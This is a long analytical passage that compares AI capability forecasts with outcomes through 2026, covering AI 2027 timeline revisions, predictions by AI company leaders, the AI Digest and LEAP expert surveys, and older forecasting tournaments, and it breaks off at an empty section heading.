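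| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's newer results and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than the three of them did.

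The August medians come with wide ranges. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave the same probabilities for June 2027 and October 2070. The authors also stated for the first time that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a government or the companies themselves slow it down, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong.

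In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. One METR report was the main reason for a large change in their estimates. Earlier in the year, a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong had asked how far a single new data point could move those estimates.

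### Objections to the model

Several readers doubt that progress on benchmarks is good evidence for the second half of AI 2027. One commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, an ordinary one up to early 2027 and then a sudden jump in which AI takes over most office work. The first could come true without the second, because most jobs include tedious and irregular tasks that AI still handles badly. One question in the post was whether AI's rapid progress in coding will lead to the full automation of AI research or whether "softer" skills are needed too. Lifland commented that everyone accepts that automating research takes more than coding, and that the disagreement is over whether AI that has mastered coding would soon acquire the other skills, either because they come with coding ability or because the AI can help to build them.

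Lifland also thought that revenue was a better guide than anecdotes about companies that struggle to use AI. Second Thoughts agreed that revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, at around $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together, but considered it low for systems as capable as the benchmarks imply. That suggests that something still prevents systems with high test scores from being as useful at work. Both could be right, since fast revenue growth shows that the obstacles are shrinking but not how many remain.

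The Second Thoughts post had also argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect gradual change predict much the same events until AI matches humans quite generally. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence earlier, but worried that it would be too ambiguous to change many minds. One example is how much AI has sped up AI research, because a gradual view gives little reason to expect a large speedup by 2026.

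Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were not getting closer, even though they use the same model and see the same data. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. He sets his own dates later than the model's because he expects it to contain undiscovered mistakes. He says the same kind of adjustment made his 2025 forecast better than the earlier model's.

His caution did not help predict the November result. In August, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's faster assumptions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The forecasters now estimate that it is doing so. They have several possible explanations for the model's error but have not settled on one.

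## Public predictions by AI company leaders

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a little weight to what researchers at AI companies predicted. The heads of these companies also publicly predict rapid progress. They usually name a date but seldom give a probability or say what would count as success. Graders therefore have to choose a test afterwards, and their choice often determines whether they judge the prediction correct.

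### Whose code counts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though people who repeat this second prediction often drop the "may".

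"The code" most naturally means everyone's code. On that reading, the prediction had not come true by its September 2025 deadline and still has not. If Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, the prediction came true about a year late.

Anthropic published the figures for early 2025 and May 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. The autumn 2025 estimate comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote after talking to Anthropic employees. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) the January range, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* takes the September 2026 figure from the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

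Nobody measures everyone's code directly. AI World (2026) looked at a million open-source repositories and counted the pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that named an AI agent as co-author. GitHub, the largest host of code, counts pull requests that an agent started, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. The Python figure is from a study in *Science* that Fortune describes.

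| Date | Anthropic's code written by AI | Code in general |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | |
| Autumn 2025 | About 50% of merged lines | Agents co-wrote 2% of open-source pull requests |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | AI wrote 29% of US Python functions on GitHub |
| May 2026 | Over 80% of merged code | Agents co-wrote 10% of open-source pull requests |
| September 2026 | Over 90% of contributions | Agents started over 40% of GitHub pull requests |

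The right-hand column mixes different measures, so its rows don't form a trend. A person may rewrite a pull request that an agent started, or submit AI-written code that leaves no trace. GitHub also looked for any sign of AI in the changes that programmers accepted. It found signs in 40–44% of changes in TypeScript, Python and Rust, and 21–34% of those in Java, C# and C++, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. Large technology companies fall between Anthropic and everyone else. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

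The word "code" is ambiguous too. Greenblatt counted lines that engineers merged into a shared codebase. He thought the share would have been closer to 90% than to 50% if he had included single-use scripts. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes.

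That autumn, Amodei defended his prediction to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Greenblatt was more troubled by these remarks than by the missed date. He read the original statement as roughly a 65% chance within six months, and estimated that his own doubts would have earned him "a little over 1 bit" of credit. One bit means having given the actual outcome twice the other person's probability, so Amodei's loss was clear but modest.

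Amodei's prediction missed its date, but a forecast of no change would have been about as far off. AI's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits just before he spoke, and by autumn it was roughly midway between that and the 90% he predicted. He also said that programmers would still decide what to build and how the parts should fit together, and that this would make them more productive. Anthropic has grown from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300.

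### Agents at work

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A few agents doing paid work somewhere would be enough to fulfil the first part of this prediction. The second part could refer to a few companies or the whole economy.

Agents for shoppers and office workers did poorly in 2025. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes web-browsing agents from OpenAI and Perplexity that struggled to attract users, and a disappointing trial in which Walmart sold goods through ChatGPT. Agents for programmers did much better, and by autumn they had probably changed the output of at least one company, Anthropic. A strict grader would look for similar changes in output at ordinary businesses. Even in 2026, Meta dropped a plan to cut some teams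 by 60% and rely on agents, according to a report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher in 2028, adding, "We may totally fail at this goal." In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal.

The date was clear, but OpenAI had not published a test that an "intern" would have to pass, and it judged the result itself. An intern with the success rates it reported in October would be useful but would need a good deal of checking. Naam adds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. The prediction was also partly a plan, because Altman could assign people and chips to making it come true. Since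 outside forecasters do not have this power, a leader who meets a target has not necessarily shown better judgement about the field than they have.

### Smarter than any human, and better than radiologists

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told an interviewer in April 2024 that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would arrive "probably next year, within two years". He did not say how to compare the two. By April 2026, the later of his two dates, AI was better than any person at many things, as computers have been at arithmetic for decades, but it still failed at work that an ordinary employee can do. Musk was wrong unless "smarter" means ahead in only some subjects. He had already changed the date by November 2024, when he was predicting artificial general intelligence by 2026, according to inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*.

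In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, then a scientist at Google and not a company leader, said, "People should stop training radiologists now" (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

This prediction combined a forecast about capability with advice about careers. By 2021 AI had matched radiologists in published tests on a few narrow tasks, such as finding cancer in mammograms, but no system could read the full range of scans. The advice was worse than the forecast, since the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and there was still a shortage.

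Hinton called his prediction "way early" in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He gave two reasons for the mistake. Hospitals ordered more scans when reading them became cheaper, and he had based his idea of radiology on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and had found a job that consisted only of reading scans. Hinton knew a lot about neural networks, but his forecast also required knowledge of hospitals, which he had little of.

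### Why two graders disagree

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and "only a little". When a leader predicts something within six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18 months.

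AI Forecast Ledger gives a much worse impression. Five of the 11 predictions in its September 2026 issue had been settled, and four of those were misses: Hinton's, Amodei's, Musk's and Altman's prediction about agents. The only hit was the prediction about Olympiad gold by Yudkowsky, who does not run an AI company.

The two disagree partly because they look at different statements. The ledger records what its editors call the loudest public predictions, which people remember because they are extreme. It omits the research intern prediction and Schmidt's correct forecast about mathematics. Bold predictions also reach their deadlines sooner. The ledger has already marked as wrong a 2024 prediction that AI would outsmart everyone by 2025. It still lists as open the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of language models, that human-level AI is a decade away.

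Statements made in the same month can set different deadlines for grading a prediction. In his March 2025 interview, Amodei said that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields were two, three or "maybe four" years away, and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. That same month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* If such systems don't appear, a grader could mark the White House prediction wrong in spring 2027 but would have to wait until 2029 to do the same for the interview.

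The graders also treat lateness differently. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a month late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Todd considers the size of the error and compares it with everyone else's. *2025 in AI predictions*, another scorecard, includes an example. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The scorecard correctly marks this as false, but a different OpenAI model solved one nine months later, decades before the median researcher in ESPAI had expected.

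Much of the remaining disagreement comes from vague wording. The ledger counts Hinton's prediction as true only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, but the sentence it quotes is about who would read scans better. *2025 in AI predictions* rejects lines of code as a measure for Amodei's prediction, and a reader replied that lines were the obvious thing to count.

Todd's rule fits Amodei's prediction only if the prediction was about Anthropic, and then only barely, since the company reported passing 90% in the eighteenth month. Todd proposed the rule after that result was known, so it has not yet had an independent test. Tripling the time allowed for longer forecasts in the same way would give Hinton until 2031 and Musk until 2030. We could not learn anything from a test that lenient, so it makes sense to apply the rule only to predictions of a year or less.

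### What leaders know and what they gain

AI company leaders see models before anyone else does. *AI #162*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that outsiders learned from a leak around the end of March 2026 that Anthropic had a powerful unreleased model called Mythos. That same month Anthropic was already asking its research staff how much the model sped up their work. The median answer was about fourfold, which the company thought somewhat high. Anyone with access to the model had an advantage in forecasting the next few months. That advantage shrinks quickly for longer forecasts, because nobody has seen the models of 2031. It is also incomplete, since OpenAI was surprised by its own Navier–Stokes proof.

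Leaders also have a commercial interest in forecasting rapid progress, because it helps them persuade investors and recruit researchers who want to do important work. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, and its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 90% figure for Anthropic's code also advertises Claude Code, the product that wrote much of that code.

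These motives don't always favour the most dramatic forecast. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but by mid-2026 he was talking more about productivity. The economist David Autor, quoted in Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026), suggests that leaders may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they expected, or realised that it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy. Altman's own account supports the first explanation. He said in May that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (quoted by Thubron in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*). Hanania, writing from outside the industry, similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like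 a Normal Technology* that insiders were right that AI would improve very fast, but that the large changes they expected in growth and jobs have not appeared.

A leader can also be sincere but biased, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to start AI companies. Amodei already expected larger models to keep improving in 2019, when training one cost a few thousand dollars and there was much less to sell. This is some evidence that he believes what he says, but it does not show that his dates are accurate.

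A reader can allow for a leader's motives by asking how likely the leader would be to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose you give a development a 20% chance, and a chief executive then says on stage that it is six months away. If you think he would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, your odds rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and your probability rises to 27%. If the claim instead appears in a document for which the company is legally liable, and would appear there 90% of the time if true but only 20% of the time if false, the factor is 4.5 and your probability rises to 53%. These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt reasons in a similar way. He puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks but believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that come with new models.

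The same approach gives extra weight to statements that a leader has no obvious reason to make, such as Altman's admission about jobs, and less to predictions about industries the leader has never worked in. In January 2026, Amodei said at Davos that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering end to end. This prediction deserves more attention than his forecast about office jobs because he can observe programming at his own company, but his company also sells the product in question, which gives him a reason to make it. In October, OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most of the longer research tasks. That suggests January 2027, the end of Amodei's range, is too early for most companies, even if Anthropic comes close.

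## Expert panels tested on questions one or two years ahead

Company leaders choose what to predict and how to word it, whereas in a forecasting survey the organisers write the questions and the rules for settling them, and everyone has to give a number. AI Digest, the website whose readers closely forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score, asked 421 people to forecast that year's AI developments. LEAP has surveyed a larger panel roughly once a month since summer 2025.

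### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and recruited most respondents through its newsletter and X posts. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers who answered ESPAI at about the same time gave 2042 for a similar milestone. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction, above 10%.

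The panelists followed AI closely and expected a lot from it. Nobody asked outsiders the same questions, so we can see how accurate the panelists were but can't measure how far their expectations differed from outsiders'.

Five of the questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Content | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
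| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 faults in real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches an engineer's reference solution. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven problems, and rival models might have scored higher if tested. On OSWorld, AI reached the 72.4% that computer science students scored on the original tasks, but the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

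The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low, partly because the survey gave respondents too low a starting score. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that they used 35% because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% from the correct starting score, still 10 points too low. Some respondents had also reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

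SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents overestimated the score. Some started from 72%, a score OpenAI had reported for its o3 model. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because o3 had made five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules allowed only one.

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled out, so the combined median of 40% was almost exactly right.

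#### Risk, revenue and public concern

The other questions were about AI's dangers, its role in the economy and public opinion of it. OpenAI rated its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical under its Preparedness Framework. Respondents forecast whether the company would report certain ratings by the end of 2025.

| Rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least medium for cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
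| At least medium for acting autonomously | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| At least high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Yes, according to Epoch AI | 0.49 |
| At least high for persuasion | 40% | Not settled | |

The average Brier score for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Without the question about chemical and similar threats, the average is 0.14, which is fairly good. Whether that question should count is debatable. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave both the question about chemical and similar threats and the one on persuasion unsettled. At the end of the year, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard for a high rating, and marked the forecast as an underestimate.

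Many respondents had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat. They may have been right, but under OpenAI's old standard, a model could also get a high rating by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningful help in creating a threat.

Respondents did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had again given them an outdated starting figure, $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

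Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The result fell within about 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% of those for Cybench, and only 58% of those for revenue. Everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes, so one surprising result could fall outside many ranges at once, and these percentages don't measure how well calibrated any individual was.

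The forecast for public concern erred in the opposite direction and was too high. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast was that this would rise to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%. People who follow AI closely easily overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, as Kokotajlo's team also did in AI 2027.

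#### Did people who expected human-level AI soon do better?

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did not score better on the benchmark questions than those who gave later dates. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference this small could easily be chance.

The people with early dates also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone can expect high scores and still give a late date. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. An important part of his disagreement with Lifland is over how much progress towards it high scores indicate, so a year of benchmark results does little to settle which of them is right. Similarly, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' accuracy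 up to 2025 was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk.

AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, which nobody can grade in full until the year is over.

### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to run it for three years. By the launch, Murphy and colleagues had recruited 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weighted to match the US population. Each wave of questions has its own topic, with forecasts ranging from a few months to several decades ahead. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which came to 1.7 million words over the first three waves.

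Expert panels have much higher response rates than surveys that contact researchers unsolicited. In the second wave of LEAP (2025), 277 experts responded, about 82% of the launch panel, compared with roughly 10% of the researchers invited to the latest ESPAI. But the institute chose LEAP's experts, so the high response rate does not make them representative of everyone who studies AI.

Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of comparisons, not much above the 5% expected by chance alone. Economists were no more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were no more optimistic than either. But only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP provides little evidence about what the builders of frontier AI expect.

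The main advantage of surveying the same people again is seeing how their views change. In the first wave and again in the eighth, about nine months later, panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's average expected levels for panelists who answered both times.

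| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public barely changed its forecasts, so its gap with the experts widened. No outcome will prove any of these forecasts right, but the revisions show that superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, responded to the evidence more than the public did.

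### LEAP's forecasts so far

The latest wave with published results ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The institute does not appear to have published a report on the panel's accuracy, and most of the questions are still open. Most of the forecasts we can check so far were too low.

In the eighth wave, the median forecasts for the METR time horizon at the end of 2026 were 3 to 3.5 hours at 80% success. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so AI was already close to the level experts expected in December. If the later estimates Naam cites are right, newer models are at roughly six to nine hours, about twice the medians or more.

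A trend line helps to explain the error. Someone who started from April's 1.5 hours and assumed a doubling every seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2024, would have forecast about 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which was the experts' median. Assuming a doubling every four months, the pace METR had measured since 2024, would have given about 6.4 hours. We don't know how panelists reached their numbers, but they forecast as if the faster trend would not last. On this question, the experts' extra knowledge gave them almost no advantage over the public.

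LEAP also asked what share of US working hours people would spend using generative AI. Experts expected 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page on the play-money forecasting site Manifold. The share had been 4.1% in November 2024, so the panel was forecasting no growth for 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose survey LEAP uses for this question, put the share at 5.7% in August 2025. That was only 1.7 points above the forecast, but about 40% higher than the share nine months earlier.

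Todd found that superforecasters were also too cautious about AI companies' revenue. LEAP's experts were too cautious about FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problems.

In the fifth wave, the institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of how well people and AI systems predict future events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's summary of the answers. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report was more cautious than the blog post about it.

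That was in February. By July the institute had found that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). This does not settle the question, because matching the forecasters is not the same as beating them. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thought that was probably true then, and he now considers the two close.

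### Questions settled by a later vote

Some important questions have no test score or government statistic that could settle them. For these, LEAP asks panelists to forecast what the panel itself will think in the future, a method LEAP's researchers call "intersubjective resolution".

In the eighth wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Because nobody is going to test a system in every occupation, panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this agreement. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050.

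A panel vote can settle almost any question, so forecasters can be rewarded for accuracy even when the question is vague. But they then have to predict how the panel will vote as well as how AI will develop. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2040. LEAP's three years also end in 2028, so the institute will have to reconvene its panelists or recruit new ones for votes that are due later.

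These votes now matter for other forecasts too. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves by 2030. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, and only after someone decides how fast progress was.

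### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI does years of research in days or weeks and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress.

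When the results came out in November 2025, the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected that the institute had left out the words "best matching". One of LEAP's researchers agreed to restore them. On 20 November, Bouchard added the more serious objection that the panelists had forecast a share of votes, not a probability.

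The researcher had defended calling the numbers probabilities, and Bouchard could not change the team's mind. Another forum user, titotal, took up the argument and succeeded. The institute corrected its forum post on 25 November and the report by 2 December. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with a worked example why the wording matters. The following version uses slightly simpler numbers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to vote "rapid" even if it doesn't, because people read the descriptions differently. The average share she should expect is

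0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, although she believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. If LEAP scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. With the same expectations about the voters, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

Bouchard compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will agree, in 2050, that a particular volcano has erupted. Nearly all or nearly none will agree, so the average percentage a forecaster should expect is close to the probability of an eruption. A forecast of votes gives us a probability only when there is little need for a vote because hardly anyone will dispute the outcome.

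Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The descriptions took up three and a half pages and did not end with a reminder of the question. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report may have been closer to what some panelists meant than the corrected one. We can't tell from the answers what each panelist meant, so 23% is weak evidence for either reading.

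Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design, arguing that the institute wants to reward accuracy and can't do that if each person both makes the forecast and decides whether it came true. A stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happens, he argued, but his forecast of how his colleagues will vote is still useful. Karger also thought the critics were giving one item too much attention, since the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions concerned AI progress in general. titotal would have asked for each expert's own probability first, and then for a forecast of the vote.

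The correction does not address Bouchard's original complaint, which was about the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no option with less progress, and Bouchard thought that calling this one "slow" would push their answers upwards. LEAP's researchers replied that the slow scenario is also the "best matching" option for anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached it in 2025. People who disagree that much about the present are unlikely to agree when they vote in 2030.

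## Why most forecasts of AI capability were too slow, and which were too fast

Since about 2021, most groups forecasting AI capability have underestimated it. Earlier capability forecasts were often too fast, and forecasts of AI's use and effects have erred in both directions. The table compares the main forecasting exercises, including a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus, and a 2016 prediction about self-driving cars by a co-founder of Lyft, the American ride-hailing company.

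| Exercise | Horizon | Group | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | 10 years | Two founders of AI | Chess, theorems, music, psychology | Too fast |
| RAND, 1964 | 10–25 years | Expert panels | Language, reasoning, office jobs | Too fast |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 3–10 years | AI researchers | 28 tasks | Easy tasks too fast, ten-year tasks about right |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 35–50 years | AI researchers | Hard mathematics | Too slow |
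| Lyft, 2016 | 5–9 years | Company leader | Self-driving cars | Too fast |
| Metaculus tournament | 6 months to over 6 years | Users of the site | Benchmarks | Too slow |
| Metaculus tournament | 6 months to over 6 years | Users of the site | Computing power, numbers of papers | Too fast |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 1 year | Professional forecasters | MATH and MMLU | Too slow |
| XPT, 2022 | 2–3 years | Experts and superforecasters | AI benchmarks, Olympiad gold | Too slow |
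| XPT, 2022 | 2 years | Experts and superforecasters | Hydrogen, carbon capture | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 1 year | People who follow AI | Benchmarks, revenue | Benchmarks mostly close, revenue too slow |
| Public predictions, 2024–25 | 6 months to 2 years | AI company leaders | Code, agents, general intelligence | Mostly too fast |
| AI 2027 | 9–16 months | AI Futures Project | Overall pace of events | Somewhat too fast |
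| LEAP, 2025–26 | A few months to 15 years | Experts, superforecasters, public | Mathematics, coding, METR time horizon, use at work | Too slow |

Some early forecasts of AI were too fast. Sarma and colleagues note that the most visible early predictions underestimated how hard perception, common sense and the necessary software engineering would be. Any explanation of why recent forecasts were too slow also has to account for these earlier errors.

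### The Metaculus questions by category

The Metaculus tournament offered cash prizes and had 111 questions, 69 of which had clear outcomes by June 2023. An Open Philanthropy analyst checked where each of these outcomes fell in the crowd's probability distribution. The crowd showed no sign of bias across the 69 questions as a whole, but it underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers that researchers would post in various branches of machine learning. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that.

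These results suggest that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. But the analyst doubted that some of the other measures were very informative about AI. One question about computing power covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

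The crowd did not forecast especially well in either direction. About 70% of its forecasts beat one that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range, and its average score was well below the site's usual level. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, as the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th percentile and its median.

Two years earlier, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* had found weak evidence of the opposite bias, with users expecting more AI progress than occurred. The two reviews covered different questions, so the difference in their findings does not prove that users became more cautious.

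### Computing power

Metaculus users' largest errors about computing power came from the price of graphics chips, which rose when the pandemic disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of them. Participants in the XPT erred in the opposite direction by underestimating spending. Those who argued for low figures expected the most expensive training run to cost less than $40 million in 2024, less than $110 million in 2030 and at most $200 million in 2050.

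The tournament forecasters who gave low figures for training costs in 2030 reasoned that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that any faster growth could not last. They also expected that companies would economise and that a shortage of text would keep models small. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was running, and Sam Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million. His figure may include more than the final training run, but the low forecasts for 2030 were close to what one company was already spending.

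Forecasters in 2022 could have reached a higher number from public information. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo had already predicted that training runs would cost more than $100 million by 2023, whereas the low forecasts in the XPT mostly started from companies' past spending.

### Historical base rates

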